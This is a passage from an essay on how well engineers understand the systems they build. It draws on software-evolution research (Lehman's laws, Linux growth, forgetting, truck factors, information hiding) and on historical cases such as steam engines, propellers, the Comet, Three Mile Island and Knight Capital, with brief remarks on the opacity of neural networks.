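Von Mayrhauser and Vans describe comprehension as a process that continues until programmers believe they understand the code. But this belief is a poor guide to whether they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this for ordinary people's understanding of familiar devices. They asked people to rate how well they understood how something worked, write a detailed explanation of it, and then rate themselves again. The ratings consistently fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

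People overrate some kinds of knowledge more than others. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their ability to explain how things work. If the same holds for builders, we should trust an engineer who says she knows how to restart a system more than one who says he knows why it fails.

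Expertise may not protect builders from this illusion about their own systems. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, described lay people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and noted recent views that scientists may not be very different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists have the illusion. Because these are arguments about scientists rather than measurements of engineers, they can only make it plausible that builders have the illusion.

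Builders have one advantage over people who only use a device, because they change their systems and find out when they were wrong. LaToza describes a developer who believed a call in a program was redundant, unaware of several situations in which the program reached that point. False beliefs like this one lead to defects, which give developers a chance to correct those beliefs. But a change tests only the beliefs it depends on. Builders probably overrate their understanding most for the parts of a system that have run without problems for years and that nobody has asked them to explain.

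Asking builders to explain the system before they rate their understanding of it should therefore make their reports more modest, but it may not make them precise. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated ones. An engineer who struggles to explain a payment service may lower her rating for the login page too, whether or not she understands it. To test her understanding, somebody who knows the system has to check her explanation, as group A did with group B's proposals, or she has to predict what a change will do and then make it.

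## How growth, forgetting and turnover erode understanding

Builders can lose the understanding they gain from changing a program. The program grows, they forget parts of it, and some of them leave.

Research on growth began at IBM, which in 1968 asked Meir Lehman, an engineer there, to study how its programmers worked. Godfrey and German (2013) recount in *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* that the programmers measured their productivity by the lines of code they wrote each day and the tests they passed. Productivity was rising by these measures, but the programmers seemed to be losing sight of the product as a whole, and Lehman thought that productivity over the product's lifetime had probably fallen.

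Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady then studied the records of OS/360, IBM's operating system for its large computers. In 1974, Lehman proposed three "laws of software evolution". *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces this first version to OS/360 alone. Lehman added to the laws and reworded them as he got data on other systems, and by 1996 there were eight. He and his co-authors later explained that they meant "laws" as the term is used in the social sciences, so one exception does not refute them.

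Lehman first limited his laws to large programs, but programs of similar size could behave quite differently. From 1980 he limited them to what he called E-type programs, which do a job in the real world. A tax program is E-type because it has to change when tax law does and because its users soon want it to do more. A program that only has to meet a fixed mathematical specification is finished once it is correct. By this definition, coding agents and chatbots are E-type.

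### Why complexity rises

According to the law of increasing complexity, an E-type program becomes more complex as it evolves unless people work to prevent it. Lehman (1979), in *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle*, blamed the way managers set objectives. They ask for features, dates and costs, but rarely for a tidy structure, which brings no immediate or visible benefit. Each change therefore degrades the structure a little. Something like this probably happened to the compiler in Naur's account, whose design decayed over ten years of additions.

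The word "unless" makes this law hard to refute, because any fall in complexity can be attributed to work done to reduce it. *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* (Israeli and Feitelson, 2010) examined 810 versions of the kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system. The kernel's total complexity rose with the amount of code, while the average complexity of a function (a named unit of code) fell, mainly because developers added many small functions. They also simplified some existing code. These results fit the law, but almost any others would too, so the law is more useful as a reminder to budget for the work of reducing complexity.

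### How growth costs builders their familiarity

*Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) gives a version of the law of conservation of familiarity in which everyone associated with a system, including its builders, must maintain mastery of its content and behaviour for it to evolve satisfactorily. Excessive growth diminishes that mastery, so the average growth from one release to the next stays constant.

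In Lehman's explanation, some time after a release, the people who work with the system know everything about it that matters to them and hardly have to think about it. The next release makes the system unfamiliar again, even to the programmers who prepared it, because each of them worked on only a few of the changes. Until the parts are put together, they can only read the code and try out pieces of it. Lehman suggested that if a release is big enough, people can regain an overall view only by using the complete system.

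Lehman thought the effort of catching up grows at least with the square of the amount of change, because people have to understand each change in the context of the others. Ten changes form 45 pairs that might interact, and twenty form 190, so doubling the size of a release roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Lehman argued for this relationship but did not measure it. He drew a curve of difficulty against release size but put no units on either axis, because he had no good measure of either quantity.

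The result is a feedback loop. When a release is small, people absorb it easily, and managers are tempted to ask for more in the next one. Eventually a release exceeds what people can absorb, and faults, delays and extra costs follow. The next release then has to be small so the builders can clean up the system and catch up on the changes. Lehman reported that releases in which the system grew by more than about twice the average amount were "minor disasters" or worse.

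If Lehman was right, the gap in understanding cannot widen quickly for long, because a team that extends its system faster than it learns will run into faults and delays that force it to slow down. This is only mildly reassuring, since such feedback doesn't address lost understanding that hasn't yet caused a fault or delay.

### Did growth stay constant?

According to the law, growth beyond what people can master makes them slow down, and average growth stays constant. Researchers have mostly tested the claim about constant growth because they can count code, whereas nobody recorded how well IBM's programmers knew OS/360.

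For about 20 releases, OS/360 grew almost linearly, with small ripples, as the law predicts. Then its growth became erratic, and the system split into two successors. Decades later, Lehman and colleagues suggested that IBM had added too much in one release to meet market demand. This is plausible, but they offered it as a hypothesis.

They then examined Fastwire, a system for financial transactions that grew from 977 to 2,699 modules over 21 releases. One of them, Władysław Turski, described its growth with the formula

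sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + E/(sᵢ₋₁)²

where sᵢ is the number of modules in release i and E is a constant that one can read as the effort that goes into each release. When the system is twice as large, the same effort adds only a quarter as many modules. This is what one would expect if growing complexity gets in the builders' way, and Lehman and colleagues counted it as support for the complexity law. But growth that keeps slowing is not constant, so they put a question mark against the familiarity law. A straight line also fitted the full set of releases about as well as Turski's curve, so Fastwire doesn't tell us much about either law.

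In 2000, Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, published a much harder test. They measured 96 versions of the Linux kernel from its first six years. They expected growth to slow down, since hundreds of scattered developers, many of them volunteers, were writing the code with little central planning. Instead it sped up. Leaving out comments and blank lines, the number of lines of code X days after version 1.0 was close to

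0.21X² + 252X + 90,055.

By this formula, Linux grew by about 250 lines a day at the beginning and nearly 1,100 a day after 2,000 days.

Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) compared Linux with other open-source systems, including other operating system kernels, and found that its accelerating growth was exceptional. Many systems grew linearly, at the constant average rate that the familiarity law predicts. Israeli and Feitelson, whose data run to 2008, found that Linux's own growth was closer to linear after version 2.5.

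The other laws had mixed results too. Israeli and Feitelson found clear support for the laws that a system in use must keep changing and keep growing. They thought the law of constant work rate probably held, because new versions came out at a fairly steady rate. But releases can contain very different amounts of work. Godfrey and Tu had found that updates within a single series of Linux versions ranged from a few hundred bytes to a few megabytes, and concluded that Linux "emphatically" did not obey this law. Godfrey and German wrote in 2013 that recent studies cast doubt on the constant work rate law, the familiarity law and the law that the process regulates itself. According to Herraiz and colleagues, most reports of the laws failing concerned free and open-source software.

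### Whether Linux refutes the law or escapes it

Linux certainly contradicted the claim about numbers for most of a decade. Whether it also counts against Lehman's claim about causes depends on what kind of code its developers were adding.

Godfrey and Tu found that drivers made up more than 60% of the Linux kernel's code. A driver translates standard requests, such as one to send data over a network, into instructions for a particular device. Drivers are often long and complicated, but they have little to do with each other, so somebody who writes a driver for a network card doesn't need to know how the sound card works. Much of the remaining code was specific to particular types of processor, and the parts that every copy of the kernel needs were small. When the researchers built working kernels, they used only 15% to 50% of the source files. A hundred new drivers could therefore make Linux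 much larger while adding almost nothing to what most of its developers had to know.

This suggests that Linux did not follow the law, but drivers do not account for all of its growth. The directories for networking and file systems also grew at least linearly, and they are harder to dismiss as separate pieces. The number of developers grew too, whereas Lehman had in mind an organisation whose staff and budget change slowly. When a project keeps attracting people, they can together master more code even if each person learns no faster.

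Linux also ran into the kind of trouble Lehman described. Version 2.4 came out late because its many new features were hard to develop and test, according to discussions that Israeli and Feitelson consulted. From version 2.6, the project moved to smaller releases every two or three months, which the two researchers interpret as a possible attempt to conserve familiarity. But adding a whole directory of sound code in version 2.5.5 had little effect on the rest of the system because the code was well separated.

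Linux's growth therefore refutes the law as a rule about total size, but it does not refute Lehman's explanation. That explanation becomes harder to test, because researchers can no longer count all new code equally. They would have to measure how much of a release each developer needs to understand, and whether that developer understands it. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a fast-growing system as a counterexample by calling its new code separable.

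### What developers forget about their own code

Builders lose understanding of a system even if it doesn't change. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues studied this in *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018) with developers from ten open-source projects on the hosting site GitHub. They invited 722 people, received 78 responses and kept 60. Each participant named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it first, rated how well they knew it from 1 (barely knowing what the file was for) to 9 (knowing its purpose, usage and structure). The researchers compared these ratings with the project's records of who had changed the file and when.

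They wanted to know whether the ratings followed the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in the nineteenth century:

R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share of the knowledge that remains, t is the number of days since the person last worked with the material, and s is the strength of the memory. If s is 1, 37% of the knowledge remains after one day. If s is 3, the same drop takes three days.

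Suppose a developer last edited a file 60 days ago and now rates her knowledge of it at 50%. Then s is about 87, and the curve predicts she will retain 25% at 120 days after the edit and 12.5% at 180. She loses the same fraction in each period, as the invented builders did in the earlier arithmetic. But Krüger and colleagues warned that memory strength depends heavily on the person, so an average would be a poor guide to any one developer.

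The curve fitted the ratings well only when other influences were weak. Developers who had edited a file more often gave higher ratings, and so did those who had written a larger share of its current code. The link with repeated editing is encouraging, because builders who keep extending a part of a system presumably refresh their memory of it. The link with ownership is less encouraging, because it reflects how other people's changes put an author's knowledge out of date, as happened to Ginac's imagined engineer. Developers who said they followed their colleagues' changes gave no higher ratings than those who did not.

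These were the developers' own ratings, and people tend to overrate what they understand. The researchers also left out participants who badly misremembered the file's length or the date of their last edit. This sensibly screened out people who had the wrong file in mind, but it probably also removed some of the worst forgetters. They excluded anyone who had last edited the file more than a year earlier, so the results don't show what developers retain after five years. The study is better evidence about what protects developers' familiarity with their code than about how fast they lose it.

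### When the people who know leave

A team can survive one member's forgetting if another still remembers. The truck factor measures how much a project depends on a few people, as the smallest number of developers who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before the project stalls.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated the truck factor of 133 popular GitHub projects. They first scored developers on each file to decide who counted as its authors. Creating the file or changing it later raised a developer's score, while other people's changes lowered it. They then removed the developer who was an author of the most files, then the next, until more than half the files had no author left. The truck factor was the number of developers removed.

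Suppose a project has ten files, and Ana is the only author of five, Ben of three and Carla of two. If Ana leaves, half the files have lost their author, which is just short of the limit. If Ben leaves too, eight files have lost their author, so the truck factor is two. Avelino and colleagues found a truck factor of one or two in 65% of the projects.

Somebody may still understand a file without an author because they reviewed every change to it, or may be able to learn it in an afternoon. The researchers surveyed developers of 67 of the projects. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the main authors had been identified, but in only 53% did they agree at least partly with the truck factor itself. The method can also overstate understanding because it took no account of forgetting. A developer who wrote a file six years ago and has not seen it since could still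 count as its author. The estimates show that authorship is concentrated in very few people, but they are weaker evidence that understanding is too.

Lehman saw another way turnover could harm a team. The people who master a new release fastest may be promoted or moved to another project as a result. The team may then repeatedly lose the people who have caught up, while those who haven't make mistakes that others have to repair.

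### How interfaces reduce what builders must know

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about a thousand parts each. Both men had to put down their work whenever a customer telephoned. Tempus built each watch in one go, so if he put down an unfinished watch, it fell to pieces and he had to start again. Hora first made stable units of ten parts, then joined ten of these into a larger unit, and then joined ten of the larger units into a watch. When he was interrupted, he lost only his work on the unit he was assembling.

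If there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Hora completes a unit of ten about 90% of the time. Tempus gets through a thousand parts without interruption only about 43 times in a million attempts. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. (A stricter calculation gives about 2,000, which would have ruined Tempus just as surely.)

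Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each unit affect each other strongly and the units affect each other only weakly. Builders can study one unit of such a system almost in isolation, and if they forget it or leave, their colleagues' knowledge of the other units still holds. Simon suspected that we may be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure. This is a concern with trained neural networks, because nobody designs their internal divisions.

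Programmers have to choose how to divide a program into modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas compared two designs for a program that makes an alphabetical index from lines of text. The obvious design has a module for each step, such as reading the lines and sorting them. These modules all use the same tables in memory, so a programmer who changes how the program stores the lines has to change every module. In the other design, one module stores the lines, and the rest can get characters only by calling its functions. Each module hides a decision that its builders may later want to change, which Parnas called information hiding. He judged, admittedly subjectively, that people could understand the first design only as a whole but could understand the second one module at a time.

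Interfaces can reduce how much a builder has to know to change a program safely. A module's interface is a short list of what other modules can rely on it to do. Suppose a program has eight modules, and each takes 20 facts to understand fully. If any module can depend on any detail of another, the builder needs all 160 facts to change one safely. If modules depend only on each other's interfaces, and each interface takes three facts to learn, she needs the module's own 20 facts and three for each of the other seven, or 41 in total. A ninth module would add three facts instead of 20, as long as the existing interfaces stay the same.

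The interface of one module, Loans, guarantees a list of all the books that readers have borrowed. Another module, Reminders, goes through the list, sends letters about overdue books and stops at the first book that isn't overdue. This works because Loans happens to list the books in order of due date, though its interface doesn't guarantee any order. One day the builder makes Loans faster, and the order changes. Loans still provides everything its interface guarantees and passes all its tests, but most readers with overdue books no longer get a letter.

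If she had known about this dependence, she would have needed only one more fact. If she has reason to suspect hidden dependences but doesn't know where they are, she has to look inside all seven other modules, which brings her back to 160 facts. A leaking interface, one that lets other modules rely on details it was supposed to hide, therefore adds the most to what she must learn when nobody knows about the leak.

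The Linux kernel's interfaces developed gradually. Godfrey and German describe how simpler internal interfaces and the ability to load drivers while the system is running reduced what driver writers need to know about the rest of the kernel. They also warn that builders may have to spend a lot of effort working around an inflexible, poorly thought-out interface. Some dependencies bypass the interfaces. *Growth, evolution, and structural change in open source software* reports that copied code is common among the drivers for SCSI, a standard for connecting disks and other devices. A mistake in the original code is probably in each copy too, and someone has to know where the copies are to fix them all.

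Interfaces also have a drawback that Parnas's comparison doesn't include. When builders no longer need to look inside a module, fewer of them do, so only one person may eventually know how it works. Godfrey and Tu found that Linux kept many old drivers in case somebody still needed them, although hardly anyone maintained them. Other kernel developers could safely ignore how such a driver worked until its interface changed and somebody had to update it.

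## When engineers caught up with their inventions and when they did not

Engineers built working steam engines and aeroplanes before anyone had a good theory of either, and the theory came later. They have also had disasters with machines whose separate parts they understood well. Comparing these cases may show what helps builders come to understand their inventions.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

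In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley in England. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Engineers already knew that air presses with about 15 pounds of force on every square inch, so they could work out that a piston 21 inches across would pull with at most about 5,000 pounds. Those who had built similar engines could also guess how much coal a new one would burn, but they couldn't explain why it burned so much.

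James Watt found one reason Newcomen's engine wasted steam when he repaired a model of it at the University of Glasgow in the 1760s. The cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, and his engines used less than half as much coal. But nobody could tell him how much more he might save, or whether hot air or alcohol vapour would work better than steam.

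The French military engineer Sadi Carnot answered these questions in 1824, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. He imagined an ideal engine that does work by passing heat from a hot body to a cold one, and can run backwards, using work to carry the heat back. If some other engine could get more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the hot body and have work left over, and it could repeat this for ever without fuel. Carnot assumed this was impossible. He concluded that no engine can do better than the ideal one, whatever substance it uses, and that the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

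Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) turned this into the science of thermodynamics. In its modern form, the limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T꜀/Tₕ

where Tₕ and T꜀ are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 40°C (313), no engine can turn more than 16% of the heat into work. With steam at 180°C, the limit is 31%. This explains why hotter steam at higher pressure saved coal, as engineers in Cornwall had already found by trying it. From 1811, they had published monthly figures for the water that each mine's engine raised per bushel of coal, and over the next three decades the average more than tripled. Hardly any of them had read Carnot.

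Carnot's theory therefore came too late to account for most of the progress in steam engines. With it, engineers could tell which improvements were worth seeking and when to stop. One formula replaced a long list of separate facts about different vapours and engines. Carnot worked this out even though he wrongly believed that heat is a fluid that passes through an engine without loss. But his theory did not help with bursting boilers, which were a problem of the strength of iron. In the 1830s the American government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate boiler explosions.

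Builders worked on steam engines for well over a century without knowing what limited the engines. This makes it hard to fully accept the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it is unprecedented for people not to understand what they have created.

### How aircraft designers managed without a full theory

Wilbur and Orville Wright worked from theories and published tables, but their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. They built a small wind tunnel and compared about 200 wing shapes. Their measurements also showed that the standard figure for air pressure on a surface was about 50 percent too high. In early 1903 they ran more tunnel tests before designing their propellers. *1903 Wright Propellers* gives one of their most important conclusions, that a propeller is a rotating wing that produces lift.

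The mathematics of the time was a poor guide because it treated air as free of friction, which implied that a body moving steadily through air meets no resistance. In 1904, the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl proposed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface, now called the boundary layer. The old mathematics works well outside this layer. If the layer slows too much, it breaks away from the wing, and the wing loses lift and meets much more drag. Prandtl's idea greatly advanced understanding, but it didn't give a designer in 1916 the best shape for a propeller.

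William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University set out to measure what the theory could not provide. They tested 125 propellers between 1916 and 1926, under a $4,000 contract from the government's new aeronautics committee (Painter 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*). The propellers came in families that differed in blade twist and other features of shape, and Durand and Lesley tested each one at various air and rotation speeds. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first 48 models, which were spread fairly regularly over the range of shapes a designer might want.

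They measured how hard each model pulled and how much effort it took to turn. Its efficiency is the useful power it delivers divided by the power it takes in:

η = TV / 2πnQ

T is the thrust, V the forward speed, n the number of revolutions per second and Q the torque, or turning force. Designers could apply the results to full-size propellers because two propellers of the same shape have nearly the same efficiency if V/(nD) is the same for both, where D is the diameter.

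Suppose a designer is considering a nine-foot propeller that will turn 20 times a second at 90 miles an hour, or 132 feet a second. V/(nD), the forward speed divided by the product of turns per second and diameter, is then 132/180, or 0.73. A three-foot model in a 40-mile-an-hour wind has the same value if it turns about 27 times a second. The designer can look up the model's efficiency at that value. Since thrust grows with n²D⁴, the full-size propeller will pull about 46 times as hard as the model. The designer can repeat this for a model with more twist to see whether it is better, without having to explain how air flows around the blades.

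Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, called this method parameter variation in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He argued that it produces a distinct kind of knowledge, which engineers need whether or not scientists have a theory. For many years, aircraft designers used the Stanford data to predict how a propeller would perform and to change it safely, though they could explain only some of what they saw. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* later used the same data to help explain how propellers act on the air and to examine whether the usual physical account was sound.

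The weakness of parameter variation is that data from one range of cases don't show where they stop applying. Durand and Lesley partly addressed this by comparing their models with five full-size propellers in flight. The government's engineers relied more on luck in 1928, when they tested a cover for aircraft engines that greatly reduced drag. NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* notes that the cover worked very well on two aircraft but would have done much less for a third. If the engineers had happened to choose the third, they might have thought little of the idea.

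### What the Comet investigation found

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954, one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of modifications to deal with every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March. Just over two weeks later, a second Comet broke up near Naples, and 21 more people died.

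This time the aircraft stayed grounded until investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, knew what had happened. The navy raised much of the first aircraft from the sea bed. Meanwhile, the investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, a crack spread from the corner of an opening and the cabin burst. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights. The wreckage showed the same kind of failure, metal fatigue, in which repeated loads gradually crack a part that could easily bear any one of them.

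Engineers had known about metal fatigue since the railway accidents of the nineteenth century, and de Havilland had tested for it. One section of cabin had survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure. But the company had earlier used the same section for a strength test, at up to twice the normal pressure. The overload had slightly stretched the metal where the stress was highest. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched part, which made it much slower to crack. The cabins that carried passengers had not had this treatment, so de Havilland was wrong to apply the result to them.

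Manufacturers afterwards tested complete structures for fatigue and designed them so that a crack in one place would not destroy the aircraft. A redesigned Comet crossed the Atlantic with passengers in 1958. The builders came to understand the problem within a few years, but only after 56 deaths and repairs based on guesses.

### Why nobody could see the state of the reactor

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carried heat away from the reactor core. A tank called the pressurizer, with steam above and water below, controlled that pressure. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding a separate loop of water stopped, and the reactor's own water heated up. As designed, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, though its fuel still gave off heat. The valve should then have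 closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for over two hours.

The operators thought the valve had closed. According to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The pipe below the valve was hot, which should have been a clue, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to high temperatures there.

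The operators also thought the reactor had plenty of water. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was usually a fair guide. When the water in the reactor began to boil, steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, and its level rose while the system as a whole was losing water. They had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control, so they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission found that if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

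More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The computer that printed the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. The control panel displayed the pressure and temperature, but nothing on it showed that this combination meant the water was turning to steam.

The designers did not understand much more. An official of Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, called the indicators' behaviour "a mysterious performance". Months later, the Commission could cite only an estimate that between none and a few tons of the fuel had melted. In fact, more than half of the roughly 100-ton core had melted.

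### Perrow's case that some accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper for the Commission, thought better training and equipment could not have prevented such an accident. He developed this into a general theory in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, and summarised it in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*.

The theory depends on two properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that its builders did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is complex, whereas an assembly line is not, because trouble in the middle doesn't interact with trouble near the end. A system has tight coupling if its steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop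 it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow argued that in a system with both, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread too fast for anyone to work out what is happening. He counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Builders can't prepare for every such combination. If a plant has 1,000 parts that can fail, they can study the 1,000 single failures, but there are about 41 billion possible sets of four. Most are harmless, but nobody can check them all to find the dangerous ones.

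The Commission also said that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable", but it blamed problems people could fix: poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on lessons. Perrow blamed the kind of system it was, and he wanted society to redesign, shrink or abandon the most dangerous systems.

Good evidence supports the Commission's view. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only 9% power, and no harm resulted. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that the same thing could be very serious at full power, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company sent none in the 13 months before the accident.

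Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), replied that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and nobody had a reasonable system for analysing them. His point holds for warnings in general but is rather unfair to the memorandum, which described the danger and a remedy. His better argument is that the experts disagreed about the remedy. Some at Babcock & Wilcox feared that keeping the emergency water on would fill the pressurizer. The company sent out the new instructions after the accident, but they proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the company changed them back to something close to the old ones.

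Perrow also predicted about 16 more serious accidents or near-accidents in the next five years. The actual number depends on what counts as a near-accident, but no American power reactor has had another meltdown. He later said that the Bhopal, Chernobyl and space shuttle Challenger disasters came from large, avoidable mistakes and so were not normal accidents in his sense. If he was right, his theory explains a smaller share of disasters than its fame suggests.

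### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous, complicated systems for years with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations trained constantly, reported small errors and made safety a goal at every level.

Perrow had argued that tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time for discussion, but that complexity calls for local control, because only the people close to the equipment can work out what is wrong. He doubted that an organisation could have both. But on the carriers, the Berkeley researchers found that crews followed a strict hierarchy in ordinary conditions and, when things got difficult, let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide, so that even a junior sailor could stop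 a landing.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of the American nuclear forces, an organisation with as much reason as any to be reliable. He found many near misses, and some came from the safeguards themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for launching fighters with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before they took off.

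Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory, though he thought it needed a fuller account of how organisations' self-interest kept them from learning from accidents. But near misses can support either theory. The Berkeley researchers could say that the officer on the runway was the kind of safeguard they had in mind, while Perrow could say that the country had been lucky. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because the Berkeley group described what reliable organisations do and did not prove that such organisations can't fail.

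The Berkeley findings have a more important limit for builders. A carrier's crew gets a great deal of practice launching and landing aircraft with equipment that changes slowly, while builders change their task each time they extend a system.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, sent millions of orders by mistake and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, explained how this happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

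The trouble began in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones. For example, it might split an order for 1,000 shares into ten orders for 100. An old feature called Power Peg did this too, and it counted the shares as it bought them so that it would stop when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, its programmers moved the counting to another part of the program. They did not test Power Peg again, so they did not find out that it could no longer stop.

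In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one, and no procedure required anyone to check his work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth still had Power Peg and kept sending out orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some four million trades. Since shortly after eight that morning, a Knight system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

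Knight's engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made the failure worse, because customers' orders still had the flag, which switched on Power Peg in the old code on those servers too. Restoring an earlier version usually helps, but the old version was no longer safe with these orders.

Interacting parts and great speed made this loss possible, but the SEC pointed out that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it, as could a test in 2005. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too. These findings come from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them, but the sequence of events is clear enough. Anyone with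 the old code, the new code and a list of the servers could have understood the problem, but nobody at Knight put them together in time.

### Five conditions for catching up

Five conditions might explain why builders caught up in some of these cases and not in others:

| | Steam engines | Propellers | Comet | Three Mile Island | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design stable long enough to study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
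| Parts that people can test alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not every interaction | Yes, but Knight did not retest Power Peg |
| Failures that leave evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the sea bed | Yes, partly by luck | Yes |
| Time between versions | Years | Years | Four years after the grounding | Years | Days or weeks |
| People paid to find out why | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes, but their warnings went nowhere | Few before the loss |

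The presence of evidence does little to distinguish the successes from the failures, because engineers had some in every case. Much of the evidence from Three Mile Island survived only because Babcock & Wilcox had never removed a temporary recorder it had installed for the plant's start-up. Such evidence helps with later accidents, but the operators needed to understand this one within about two hours.

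Paying people to investigate is not enough either, as the Davis-Besse memorandum shows. The engineer had found out why the operators acted as they did, but his finding didn't reach the people who needed it. Carnot, by contrast, worked largely on his own. Testing parts separately helps when the fault lies in one part, as it did in the Comet's cabin, but it would not have revealed the combined effect of a stuck valve, a misleading light and a rising water level.

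A stable design and time between versions look more important. Durand and Lesley could spend ten years on propellers because designers were still using similar ones when they finished. But time doesn't help if nobody uses it. Power Peg sat on Knight's servers, broken and unchanged, for seven years. Builders also have some control over how much time they get. After the Comet's first crash, its engineers left themselves no time to spare by letting it fly again before they knew the cause. After the second crash, they kept it on the ground and found the cause within months.

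Whether engineers seem to have caught up with an invention depends partly on the period we judge them over. We judge steam and flight as successes over decades, but Three Mile Island and Knight as failures over a morning. In April 1954, the Comet would have looked like a failure too. Investigators eventually explained all three disasters, but too late for the builders to prevent the damage.

### Why famous cases are a poor sample

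Five cases are too few to test five conditions, and these five weren't chosen at random. People remember Three Mile Island because the core melted, and steam and flight because the theories succeeded so well. Researchers who hope for a theory of deep learning like to cite steam and flight as precedents for the same reason. Most technologies are in neither group. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, for example, and still can't fully explain how they make people unconscious. They manage by measuring doses and watching patients closely.

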